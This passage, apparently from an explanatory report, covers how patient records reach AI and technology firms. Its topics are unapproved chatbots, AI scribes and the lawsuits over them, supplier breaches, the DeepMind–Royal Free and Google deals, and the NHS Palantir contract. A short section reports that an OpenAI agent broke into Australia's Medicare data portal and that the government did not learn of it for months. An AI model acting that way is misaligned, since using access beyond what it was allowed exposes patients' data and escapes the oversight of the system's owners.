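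OpenEvidence tells physicians not to enter anything that identifies a patient. That helps, but a question, like a note, can still identify a patient without a name, for example by mentioning a school bus driver who has been drinking more since her divorce.

The contracts are also confusing. A hospital needs a business associate agreement with any company that handles PHI for it, but OpenEvidence also offers these agreements to individual doctors, who can accept them on screen. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* warns staff that these individual agreements do not cover MaineHealth's data. The health system had tried to negotiate its own agreement but had not reached acceptable terms. A doctor can therefore see "HIPAA Compliant" on the product's homepage, accept the agreement in good faith, and still send out records without the hospital's authority.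 OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) sets a simpler rule for business customers, who may not use the services with PHI unless they have a business associate agreement.

Nobody has a good count of how often this happens. In a survey of 518 health workers published by Wolters Kluwer, 17% had used an AI tool that their employer had not authorised and 40% had come across one. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a rival to OpenEvidence, so it has a reason to worry hospitals about unapproved tools. Not all unauthorised use involves patient data. But staff may be reluctant to admit breaking a rule, and one upload can involve thousands of people, as it did at Johns Hopkins.

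Some hospitals have tried to control OpenEvidence instead of blocking it. Mount Sinai links to it from the patient's record but does not give the company access to patient data. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles lets the software use information from the record, on the condition that OpenEvidence does not store it. On 3 December 2026 the company offered to connect its platform to the record system of any US hospital for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The offer includes a business associate agreement with the whole institution (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). The agreement would fix the contract problem wherever the hospital and the company can agree on terms. But connecting the systems could also send the company far more patient information than doctors now type in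 by hand.

### Tools that record the consultation

AI scribes, which are note-taking tools for clinicians, send patient data to a company as part of their normal operation. The clinician's app sends audio of the whole conversation to the vendor's servers, where software drafts the note. If a patient talks about her divorce for five minutes and her doctor keeps only one sentence of it in the hospital's chart, the vendor has still received all five minutes.

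The lawsuits described here all involve Abridge, a Pittsburgh company. Abridge's standard contract, the *Business Associate Agreement*, lets the company use protected health information (PHI) to create de-identified data. The contract restricts only PHI, and HIPAA doesn't apply to de-identified data, so Abridge can use the de-identified data to improve its products unless a separate service agreement forbids it.

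The terms are less clear for a hospital that stops using Abridge. One clause requires Abridge to return or destroy PHI that it does not need for its own administration or legal duties. In the next, the hospital agrees that, "except in certain limited circumstances", returning or destroying the data will not be feasible, and that Abridge will keep the data under its terms with users of its consumer apps. The second clause may be meant only for patients who use those apps, but the wording does not make this clear. A large hospital may negotiate better terms.

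The contract also requires the hospital to guarantee that it has obtained any consent the law requires, and it gives patients no rights. If a clinician forgets to ask for consent, the patient's complaint is therefore likely to be against the hospital first, as most such complaints have been so far.

Jose Saucedo, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, brought the first of these cases in November 2025. Sharp had started using Abridge that April, according to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). Saucedo says that a Sharp clinic recorded his appointment in July without asking him, and that he found out by reading his medical notes. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* explains that California generally requires everyone in such a conversation to consent to a recording.

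Saucedo also alleges that his notes recorded a consent he never gave. Accounts of the complaint differ on how the statement got there. Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* says the clinic is accused of marking patients as having consented. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes false statements in notes that the tool generated, and lists a second California case, Stewart v. Kurien, with similar claims. If the tool did insert the statement, a clinician who approved the draft without reading it closely could have unintentionally created a false consent record.

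According to a summary of the complaint written by Glacis, a technology company, Sharp told Saucedo that the audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that he could not have it removed sooner. ArcaMax reports that he is asking the court to let him sue on behalf of other patients, and that he cites a state law allowing damages of $5,000 per violation. Sharp said that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities but declined to comment on the case, which was still open in April 2026.

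That month, patients sued two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court. They are suing under laws including California's wiretapping and medical confidentiality laws and the federal Wiretap Act, according to HIPAA Journal. Alston & Bird, a law firm, points out that the patients argue the hospitals broke the law "at the moment of interception". On this theory, it would not matter how securely Abridge, which is not a defendant, stored the audio or how soon it deleted it.

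More suits followed in November 2026. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports one under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. In the Dayton Children's case in Ohio, a parent whose two children received care there, including mental health care, says nobody mentioned the recording. The parent wants the court to stop the hospital from using the tool. Van Alstin reports that the hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

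The hospitals can reasonably defend the tools themselves. A nurse practitioner at Dayton Children's told a local television station that Abridge saved typing, made notes more accurate and gave staff a better work-life balance. Abridge also gives clinicians a script for asking permission to record, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. If clinicians skip the script, the clinic can train them to use it. But the script may not cover later use of the recording to improve a product, which is the other issue in the Dayton complaint.

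A lawsuit over an AI that takes pizza orders could affect companies that sell AI medical scribes. California's wiretapping law treats a company that listens to a conversation differently depending on whether it is a third party or a tool of one of the speakers. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes an August 2025 ruling in which a federal judge allowed a customer to sue ConverseNow, whose AI answers restaurants' telephones. The judge asked whether the company was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, even if it had not done so. Under that test, a scribe vendor whose contract allows it to de-identify recordings and keep the results might well count as a third party. However, the ruling only let the case continue, and other judges have used a test that is more favorable to vendors.

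Patients may also struggle to prove what happened in the exam room. AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge compared the audio to a doctor's handwritten notes and held that patients have no right to the recordings. A recording would often be the best evidence of whether the clinician asked for consent. A patient who sues might still get it through the court if the vendor has not already deleted it.

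### Breaches at suppliers

The theft from Change Healthcare, a company that passes bills and payments between US doctors, pharmacies and insurers, was far larger than any of these cases. In February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to log in through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They copied files and, nine days after getting in, encrypted the company's systems, which left many hospitals and pharmacies unable to bill insurers for weeks. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that the company had paid a $22 million ransom, but a second criminal group later claimed to have the data.

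Change Healthcare eventually told the US health department that the theft had affected about 192.7 million people, more than half the population. Many of them had never heard of the company. The stolen files included diagnoses, test results and insurance details, with names attached.

The attack did not depend on AI, but hospitals that buy AI products are adding suppliers of the same kind. A company that serves hundreds of hospitals holds data from all of them, and one weak login can expose all of it. A breach at a scribe vendor could also expose conversations that were never entered in a patient's chart.

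Cyberattacks on American healthcare seem to have increased during 2026. Comparitech, a security research company, counted 64% more ransomware attacks and claims of attacks in the third quarter than in the second, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The figure is a weak guide to the danger for patients because it includes criminals' unverified claims and counts attacks rather than the number of people affected, which can range from a hundred to a hundred million in a single attack.

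### Chatbots that patients connect to their records

Patients can also send out their own records by connecting them to Health in ChatGPT. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group unrelated to the record vendor Epic, said that sharing records this way "would remove the HIPAA protection". An article reproduced on EPIC's page *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) adds that OpenAI's terms of service then govern the data, and that the company can change those terms at any time.

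OpenAI has promised more than the law requires. When it introduced an early version of the feature in January 2026, it said it would not use conversations in the health section to train its foundation models. The same month, as it prepared to test advertising in ChatGPT, it said it would not sell users' data to advertisers or show advertisements next to conversations about health. OpenAI's usual policy is to erase chats within 30 days after users delete them, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them.

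The exception for legal reasons applied in 2025, when a federal court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected, but the order stayed in force for several months. Such an order can prevent a company from deleting a patient's data even when it intends to.

Anna could see whether an advertisement appeared beside a question about her lungs, but not whether OpenAI had left her conversations out of its training data or whether a deleted chat survived in a backup. Membership tests would not help her much, because they are unreliable evidence about a single record. She would have to trust the company, or a regulator or auditor with access to its systems. This is a weakness, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has broken its promises. Many patients may think the risk is worth taking if the chatbot explains a test result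 that their doctor had no time to discuss.

### An agent that broke in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using software tools and often the internet.) "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

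On that account few patients, if any, suffered serious harm. The incident is still troubling because the usual protections are designed for either contracted suppliers or criminals, and OpenAI was neither. Abridge, for example, must tell a hospital within ten business days of learning that it has used PHI in a way their contract forbids. A company whose agent ends up in someone else's system has no such contract with the system's owner. In this case about three months passed.

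### How the routes compare

| Route | People affected | Evidence | How new is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved tools | Over 100 at Monument Health; 3,182 at Johns Hopkins | Hospitals' own findings | Old habit, stronger temptation |
| Recording tools | Unknown, possibly very many | Disputed allegations in lawsuits | Mostly new |
| Supplier breaches | 192.7 million at Change Healthcare | Company's report to the health department | Old |
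| Chatbots linked to records | No known leak | Company terms and promises | Old gap, much richer data |
| Autonomous agents | Effects "minor" in Australia | Government statements | New |

Breaches at suppliers expose far more patients than any other kind of leak. The Change Healthcare theft affected about 60,000 times as many patients as the Johns Hopkins upload. Criminals were stealing records from billing companies long before hospitals bought chatbots, so the risk did not begin with AI. AI adds to it mainly by giving more companies a copy of the records.

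Unapproved use is also an old problem, because staff have long emailed files to themselves or looked things up on convenient websites. But a search engine needs only a few words, while a chatbot gives a better answer when the doctor pastes in the patient's whole history. Patients could also send their records to health apps before ChatGPT existed, but a general chatbot can combine those records with what the user has told it about work, money or marriage.

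Doctors have dictated notes to outside typists for decades, but they dictated a summary after the patient had left. Cheap transcription made it practical to record the whole visit. Of the AI-specific ways that patient data escapes, this may affect the most people, because it happens at every appointment where a clinician turns on the recording tool. No one knows how many of those patients never agreed to be recorded, and lawsuits over the recordings may not answer that, since a hospital can pay to end a case without admitting anything.

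Agents are the newest route and the least documented. The comparison is also skewed towards breaches that someone has to report. American hospitals and their suppliers must notify the health department of large breaches, so those appear in official figures. But if a doctor pastes one patient's history into a chatbot at home, the hospital is unlikely to find any trace of it.

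## What do technology companies receive from hospitals, and on what terms?

Technology companies received most of the patient data they hold from hospitals, under contracts that determine who may see the records, who may train a model on them, who owns the model and what happens when the deal ends.

Hospitals rarely publish their contracts with technology companies. The terms of the best-known ones came out through journalists, regulators and lawsuits, so the public record over-represents deals that went wrong.

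### Five types of deal

The table gives typical terms, though individual contracts vary a lot.

| Type | Who sees the records | Who may train on them | Who owns the model | When the deal ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | Company staff who provide the service, often with names | The company, if the hospital instructs it to | Usually the company | Company returns or destroys the records |
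| Licence to de-identified data | Company researchers, without names | The company | Usually the company; the hospital may get a licence | Company stops using the records but may keep the model |
| Joint development | Both sides | Both sides | Negotiated | Hospital keeps any shares or royalties |
| Pooled dataset | The pool's staff; customers see records without names | The pool, and customers if its terms allow | Usually whoever trained it | Hospital stops sending records; past uses stand |
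| General AI model for staff | Hospital staff; the company's servers process them | Nobody, under OpenAI's hospital terms | The company | Hospital loses the model; the contract governs stored records |

Under a service contract, the company may use the records only for the job the hospital gave it. NHS England has this kind of contract with the American data company Palantir. A licence lets the company do its own research, within limits the hospital sets.

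In joint development, the hospital takes a share of the proceeds, which may be worth little. Sensyne Health, a British company, gave NHS trusts shares and promised them royalties in return for access to anonymised records. By 2022 the company had run short of cash and its shares had lost almost all their value.

Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, also took shares. In 2018 *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported that it had given Paige, a start-up founded by hospital insiders, exclusive rights to use its archive of 25 million tissue slides. Some of the hospital's pathologists objected to a few colleagues profiting from everyone's work. In August 2025 Tempus, a much larger diagnostics company, bought Paige for about $81 million, well under what investors had put into it. Tempus said it gained a dataset of almost seven million digitised slides. A hospital that licenses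 data to a small company may therefore end up dealing with a large one it did not choose.

Hospitals have more bargaining power if they pool their records and own the pool. A group of American health systems founded Truveta for this purpose, and it sells access to de-identified records. In January 2025, the drug company Regeneron and the gene-sequencing company Illumina joined 17 health systems in investing $320 million in Truveta. Hospitals that contribute records to Epic's Cosmos database get access to the pooled data but no share in the business.

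### DeepMind and the Royal Free

The Royal Free is an NHS trust that runs several London hospitals. In July 2015 its clinicians asked DeepMind for help with acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys that has few early symptoms but shows up in blood tests. DeepMind built an app called Streams, which checked patients' results with a standard NHS formula and sent alerts to clinicians' phones. Streams did not use AI, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), a group of outsiders the company had invited to scrutinise its work.

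The eight-page agreement that the trust signed with Google UK in September 2015 covered much more than this app (Powles and Hodson, 2017, *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*). Besides kidney alerts, it allowed Google to build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It did not rule out machine learning or require Google to keep the records apart from its other data. DeepMind publicly promised never to link the records to Google accounts, but the agreement did not include that promise.

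Under this agreement, the Royal Free sent identifiable records on about 1.6 million people, followed by a live feed of new records. The records included five years of admissions and blood tests, and some contained clinicians' notes. The trust did not ask the patients for permission or tell them about the transfer. The agreement was due to end in September 2017, when DeepMind would have to return the data and destroy its copies.

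When clinicians need a patient's record for that patient's "direct care", British rules let them share it without asking the patient, because a patient who seeks treatment implicitly agrees to this. The Royal Free London trust relied on that rule. In a July 2016 letter to the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, the trust contrasted Streams, which clinicians would use to treat patients, with tools that search a whole population's records for trends (Royal Free London, 2016).

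Powles and Hodson doubted that the risk of kidney injury justified transferring so many patients' records to DeepMind. The trust estimated that kidney injury affects a little more than one in six inpatients, so as many as five in six might never need the app. The records also covered people who had left the hospital years earlier or had died. They argued that if a small chance of future kidney injury justified the transfer, DeepMind could hold the record of every NHS patient.

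Another difficulty was that nobody was using Streams to treat patients when the records arrived. DeepMind designed the app with invented data, then used real records to test its safety. In a later lawsuit, Google's witness said the tests used the records of 200 to 300 patients, while the claimant pointed to a regulator's letter that referred to 1.6 million. The Court of Appeal did not decide which figure was correct in *Prismall v Google* (2024). Both could be right if DeepMind stored and formatted everyone's records but displayed only a few hundred patients' records during tests.

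The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law. Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* summarises the findings. The ICO found that testing an app was not direct care, and that a patient who had gone to the emergency department would not expect their records to be used for it. Patients had not known about the transfer and so could not object. The trust had also failed to show that it needed to send 1.6 million records, and its agreement with DeepMind did too little to limit which records DeepMind received and how it used them.

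The ICO ruled against the Royal Free and not DeepMind because it regarded the hospital trust as the data controller and DeepMind as a processor acting on the trust's instructions. The trust signed an undertaking to change its practices and was not fined.

DeepMind's *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* stressed this distinction and added that nobody had questioned the security of the data. But the company admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and people's fears about a large technology company working in health. It said it should have announced the work at the start and that the 2015 agreement should have been more detailed.

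In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, lawyers at the firm A&O Shearman called DeepMind's involvement largely "a red herring", arguing that the trust would have broken most of the same rules by testing an app it had built itself.

That is true of the failure to inform patients, but it does not settle whether DeepMind was only a processor. Powles and Hodson had argued a few months before the ruling that DeepMind was probably a joint controller. The trust had hired the company for skills the trust lacked, and DeepMind seemed to have a lot of freedom in how it handled the data. A contract cannot make a company a processor just by calling it one. If the ICO had agreed, DeepMind would have shared responsibility for the breach.

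There was never agreement on whether testing Streams was direct care. A law firm that the trust hired to audit Streams concluded in May 2018 that the testing could count as direct care and that the trust had therefore not breached its duty of confidence, but the National Data Guardian disagreed.

By then the trust had replaced the 2015 agreement. Royal Free London's *Request for Information* (2016) describes a new five-year contract, signed in November 2016, with a more precise list of services and stricter commitments on privacy. DeepMind published the contract with some parts blacked out.

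### The app moves to Google

In June 2018 the review panel's chair, Julian Huppert, warned that DeepMind's assurances about its independence from Google were not binding. BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) reports that Huppert wanted a formal public commitment that would still hold if Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who had given the assurances, left.

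Five months later, Google announced that it would take over Streams and the team behind it. The Royal Free told Digital Health (*Royal Free*, 2018) that it still controlled the data and that "nothing will change without our consent". But Phil Booth of medConfidential, a health privacy group, told IT Pro (*Google swallows DeepMind's health division*) that DeepMind's owners had "handed the Health team to Google, data included".

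The trust was right that a change in a supplier's ownership does not give the supplier new rights over the data. But patients had heard for two years that DeepMind kept their records separate from Google, and that separation depended on how Google chose to organise its businesses. The Royal Free stopped using Streams for kidney injury in about November 2019 and had dropped it entirely by the end of January 2023.

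### Why the British class action failed

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind, but not the trust, on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He claimed misuse of private information and asked for damages for loss of control over it.

English law allows one person to sue for a large group only if everyone in it has "the same interest". Both sides accepted that each of the 1.6 million people therefore needed a realistic chance of winning, so the courts had to consider the weakest claim anyone in the group might have. Such a claim might belong to a man who went to the emergency department with a sprained wrist, told his friends about it online, and has a record showing only that he attended and had an X-ray. The High Court judge held that someone whose record contained so little, and who had already made it public, had no realistic prospect of success, and dismissed the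 whole claim in May 2023.

Prismall could not overcome this by pointing to patients with HIV or cancer, because not everybody shared their stronger claims. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Court of Appeal upholds strike out of representative action* (2025) reports that the court said such group claims would always be "very difficult to bring", because each person's expectation of privacy depends on the circumstances.

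The Court of Appeal said it was not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that some might, if they were not too late to sue. But a patient would have to spend a great deal on lawyers to win what might be a small sum.

### Google and Ascension

The Royal Free's agreement was unusual in Britain, but American hospitals often share named records with companies under service contracts. In November 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ascension, one of the largest health systems in the United States, was sending Google the records of millions of patients, including names, birth dates, diagnoses and test results. At least 150 Google employees could see much of the data, and neither organisation had told patients or their doctors.

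As Ascension's business associate, Google was moving the health system's records to its own cloud and building a tool that would let clinicians search a patient's whole chart. HIPAA does not require a hospital to ask patients before hiring a company for such work, or to tell each of them which company it has hired. The US health department opened an inquiry after the report appeared.

Google replied that it followed HIPAA, could use the data only to provide services to Ascension and would not combine them with data from its consumer products. This defence is reasonable because hospitals already give records that name patients to the companies that run their record systems, and doctors using a search tool need to see which patient each result belongs to.

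According to the *Journal*, Google had assigned dozens of engineers to the project without charging Ascension, because it hoped to sell similar products to other health systems. A rule that the company may use records only to serve one hospital doesn't stop its engineers from using what they learn there to build products for others, which they can do without copying any records.

### Google and the University of Chicago

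In an earlier project, Google used patient records for research rather than to provide a service. Under an agreement signed in December 2016, the University of Chicago sent it the records of every adult treated at its hospital from January 2010 to June 2016. The partners wanted to train models to predict events such as a patient's return to hospital.

The university was supposed to remove names and other direct identifiers but keep treatment dates. It also sent doctors' notes. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois pointed out that a California university in the same study provided neither dates nor notes.

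The agreement called the records a "limited data set". Under HIPAA, such data can include full dates, unlike Safe Harbor data, but the recipient must promise not to identify anyone. They still count as protected health information, although the appeals court later called the records "anonymized".

The agreement let Google use the records only to find important medical information and to develop and test predictive models, and it barred Google from trying to identify anyone. In return, the university got a permanent licence to use the trained models and their predictions, but only for "internal non-commercial research purposes". The parties to the later lawsuit disputed whether Google kept all other rights, and the district court found it unclear exactly what the university had received. Google had meanwhile applied for a patent on a system that predicts medical events from health records.

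Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, sued both organisations. He had carried a phone with Google apps that, he alleged, recorded his location. Google could therefore match the times his phone was in the hospital to the dates in the records and identify his, though he did not allege that it had done so.

The district court dismissed the case in 2020, mainly because Dinerstein had not shown the financial loss that a contract claim requires in Illinois. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023) reached the same result for a more basic reason. To sue in a federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury or, to get an order preventing one, face an imminent risk of it. The court found neither:

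- Nobody had identified Dinerstein, and the contract forbade Google to try, so the risk was speculative.
- He had not paid the hospital a separate fee for confidentiality, so he had not overpaid for his care.
- Patients in Illinois do not own their medical records, and he could not claim an injury just because the university had gained something.
- A broken contract is not in itself a concrete injury.

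The university also had a good argument that Dinerstein had consented. He had signed a form allowing it to share his information for approved research. The form warned that the research might have commercial value and said he would receive none of it.

The Seventh Circuit's reasoning about risk is less convincing. The court relied heavily on Google's promise not to identify patients, but patients have no way to check whether Google keeps it. If a Google employee matched the records to location data, Dinerstein would probably never find out, so he could not make the allegation the court wanted. The court also did not resolve the main dispute. The hospital had promised to get written permission before selling medical information, and the court did not decide whether exchanging records for a software licence was a sale.

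### What hospitals are signing now

When OpenAI (2026) launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January, it named eight customers, including Boston Children's Hospital and the hospital chain HCA Healthcare. It said that each organisation would keep control of its patient data and that OpenAI would not train models on anything shared with the product. Hospitals can sign a business associate agreement, choose where OpenAI stores their data and hold their own encryption keys. A hospital with its own keys can withdraw them when it stops using the product, which should make any encrypted data left behind unreadable.

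The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, which gives its staff and students a version of ChatGPT, describes similar terms. It has a business associate agreement with OpenAI, which may not train on its data, prompts or responses.

In July 2026 Sheba Medical Center, Israel's largest hospital, became OpenAI's first hospital partner outside the United States. Sheba Medical Center (2026) announced that OpenAI would not train its models on the hospital's data, would isolate patient information and would allow audits. Sheba will add its own treatment protocols so that the models' answers match its usual practice.

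According to Calcalist's *OpenAI picks Israel's Sheba as first hospital outside the U.S*, the Israeli hospital Sheba will be an OpenAI customer and will also provide "feedback, research, and real-world clinical insights" to guide future products. In exchange, Sheba will get early access to new models, and its staff will take part in developing them.

The public terms do not clearly separate data from feedback. Suppose a Sheba doctor asks about a patient, sees a mistake in the answer and explains what the answer should have been. The question is clearly Sheba's data, but the correction could be either, and it is what a developer would want for improving a model. Sheba's announcement does not explain how the contract treats such corrections or how long OpenAI keeps what doctors type. *Sheba Medical Center Partners with OpenAI* (Pennic, 2026) reports a guarantee that OpenAI will retain nothing,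 but Sheba's announcement does not include one.

OpenAI's promise not to train on hospital data is still an improvement on the Royal Free's 2015 agreement, which had no such limit. OpenAI probably gives up less by making this promise than DeepMind would have. A company that wants to predict kidney injury needs thousands of patients' blood results, whereas a general model has already learned a lot of medicine from published text. Its maker instead lacks customers and expert opinion on the model's mistakes.

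The amount of patient data passing through these systems is still likely to grow. In September 2026, ChatGPT for Healthcare gained a link to Epic's record software, which Bruce (2026) discusses in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*. Cloud companies are also making deals that cover much of a hospital's computing. *Ohio State Wexner Medical Center and Microsoft Ink 5-Year Partnership* (Pennic, 2026) describes a plan to develop "smart hospitals" together and move 80% of the medical centre's computing to Microsoft's cloud.

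### Who captures the value?

Hospitals often supply the records and get a free or cheap tool, while the company keeps the software and what it has learned. DeepMind did most of its early NHS work without charge. The Royal Free had paid it no fees by mid-2017, according to The Irish Times' *UK health authority broke law in giving patient data to Google DeepMind*. The trust did benefit from DeepMind's app, Streams, which nurses said saved them up to two hours a day.

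The trust and DeepMind set out their expectations in a non-binding memorandum in January 2016. Powles and Hodson report that the trust hoped for "reputational gain" and a place at the forefront of a promising technology. DeepMind most wanted data for machine-learning research, but also somewhere to test its products and advice from clinicians on what to build.

Companies can fairly say that records are worth little until someone does a lot of work on them. In its response to the review panel, DeepMind argued that the value also comes from machine-learning, clinical and software skills, and from putting messy data into a usable form. Its suggestions for repaying the hospitals included discounts, direct payments, a share of revenue, and returning an improved dataset for public research. Companies also bear the cost of failure. Streams is no longer in use at the Royal Free, and there is no public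 evidence that Google made a profit from it.

If a product succeeds, these contracts give the hospital little claim on it. The University of Chicago's licence covers internal research, so it may not allow the hospital's doctors to use the model to treat patients. The hospital might have to pay for a product its own records helped create. Its patients had already agreed to receive nothing, although they may benefit from better care.

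Free work can also become expensive later. The review panel worried that DeepMind might gain "excessive monopoly power". MobiHealthNews' *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat* quotes the panel's warning about technology companies that lock customers into systems they can't easily replace. DeepMind said it wanted to link at least part of its charges to the benefits it delivered. A hospital could more easily hold a company to such pricing if the two agreed on the later price before the free period began.

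Outsiders can rarely judge whether a hospital got a good deal, because they don't know the price. The Royal Free refused to tell a reporter what Streams would cost, saying the terms were commercially sensitive, according to Business Insider's *The NHS refused to reveal how much it's paying Google's DeepMind*. Other trusts considering the app could not use the Royal Free's price in their own negotiations, but DeepMind knew what each customer had agreed to pay.

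## What has the NHS learned from its data contract with Palantir?

In November 2023 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, hired a group of companies led by Palantir to provide its Federated Data Platform. Palantir also works for armed forces and immigration authorities. The contract sets much stricter limits than the Royal Free's 2015 agreement with DeepMind, but it still led to disputes over who could see patients' names and how easily the NHS could change supplier.

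### How the platform works

Hospital staff scheduling an operation may have to check the patient's needs in one computer system and find a free operating theatre in another. The platform connects to these systems and shows their information together. Staff use it to manage waiting lists, beds, theatres and discharges.

According to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Powell, 2026), each participating hospital trust and each integrated care board (a local body that plans and pays for care) has its own version of the platform and is the controller of the data in it. NHS England runs a national version for planning, which is meant to hold no names or NHS numbers.

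Records going to the national version first pass through the National Data Integration Tenant, which NHS England's *NDIT system level security policy* (2025) calls a "secure national safe haven". They arrive with names attached, and privacy software pseudonymises them before they move on. NHS England bought this software separately, from the American health-data company IQVIA, so that Palantir would not supply both it and the platform.

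### What the contract says

The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years, although Computer Weekly gives a maximum of £480 million. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the NHS committed to only three years, from March 2024 to March 2027, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice.

Palantir is only a data processor. It may not sell or market NHS data, even in anonymised form, or use them to develop its own products, so it may not train an AI model on them. The data must stay in Britain, and Palantir's staff and contractors in other countries may not access personal data on the platform.

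### Who could see patients' names?

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on a leaked NHS England briefing about the safe haven. Until then, anyone working there had to apply for access to each dataset. The briefing described a new administrator role that would give some outside staff, including Palantir's, "unlimited access" to identifiable data with a single approval. Outside workers had asked for this because separate applications were "too inconvenient", according to Digital Health News' *Palantir to be granted ‘unlimited access’ to NHS patient data* (2026). The official who wrote the briefing warned that the change could damage public confidence and recommended capping the number of outside administrators.

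NHS England replied that outside staff needed government security clearance and a director's approval. Palantir said that using the data for anything beyond the customer's instructions would be illegal and also "technically impossible", because the NHS oversees detailed access controls.

The contract forbids such use, but the claim that it is impossible goes too far. In its *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification*, NHS England accepts that engineers working in the safe haven could access identifiable data, though it says they do not do so routinely. Access controls can stop an engineer from opening a dataset without permission, but they can't detect whether an engineer with permission is fixing a fault or looking up a neighbour.

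Few people were involved. In *NHS*, a written answer to the House of Lords on 10 June, Baroness Merron (2026) listed three Palantir contractors with administrator access. Another 22 outside contractors, 19 of whom worked for Palantir or its partners, had access limited to particular projects. Five days later NHS England counted 33 in this second group and explained that the number changes because access is temporary. The safe haven also held only a few datasets, such as those on cancer waiting times.

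NHS England stated in its data protection impact assessment, a document that sets out who can use data and what the risks are, that only NHS staff would see identifiable records. Contractors had access too, but NHS England's adviser, the National Data Guardian (2026), had reviewed the assessment and did not know this. NHS England apologised for the error, although an official told MPs that its website had described the arrangement correctly since January 2024.

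The main safeguard against misuse is now a monthly audit of the access logs by a team at NHS England. External administrators also need fresh approval every three months. The audit should discourage engineers from looking at records without a reason, but it would detect misuse only afterwards, and NHS England both grants the access and checks how people use it. The National Data Guardian said in July that she could not independently verify NHS England's view that suppliers need the access. In her statements, she does not allege that anyone misused a record.

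### How lock-in arises

Vendor lock-in means that a customer cannot leave a supplier without heavy cost or disruption. It can happen even if the customer owns all its data, because staff also depend on the software that organises the data, the applications built on that software and their own knowledge of how it works.

A platform needs a data model, which defines terms such as "bed" and "patient" and how they relate, so that records from different hospitals can be combined. NHS England owns the standard model it commissioned, and Palantir owns Foundry, the underlying software. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt advised MPs to make sure the NHS model contained none of Palantir's intellectual property and to get a warranty from the company. Officials told the same hearing that the model was transferable.

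Applications are harder to move. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault in which each hospital has a safety deposit box. A hospital that changes banks can take what is in its box, but it has to leave behind some of the vault's tools it used to make those contents. So even if the NHS owns the design of a theatre-scheduling application, it may have to rebuild the application to run it on another company's software.

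Staff also get used to one system, and an organisation with few technical experts of its own relies more on those of its supplier. NHS England says its own employees develop and maintain many of the national products. But NHS England and the care boards have been cutting jobs, and Hennessy told the committee that some people with the necessary skills had left through redundancy.

The contract has terms meant to make leaving easier. The NHS can export its data at any time, and Palantir must help move data and services to a new supplier. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, written for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) points out that this help can last up to 24 months after the contract ends.

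Hospitals that had little technology before they adopted the platform depend on it most, because they have nothing to go back to. Greater Manchester's care board is in a much stronger position because it built its own system from components it can replace one at a time. That system also includes records from family doctors and social care, which the national platform lacks. This shows that the NHS can plan local services without Palantir. It is weaker evidence that hospitals can run day to day without the company, since Greater Manchester's own hospitals use some of the platform's tools.

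### Why Palantir is staying until 2029

The contract would have expired in March 2027 unless the government extended it, and NHS England had to give Palantir notice by December 2026 if it did not intend to extend it. MPs and journalists often inaccurately called this a "break clause".

Two parliamentary committees wanted the government to let the NHS's contract with Palantir expire. In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the public sector's dependence on a few large suppliers, naming Palantir, Microsoft and AWS (Amazon's cloud business), and described the government as "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence. Pulse reported that the committee recommended building a replacement in-house or finding a British one. In July, the Health and Social Care Committee argued in a letter quoted by The JC that other tools could deliver the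 same or similar benefits.

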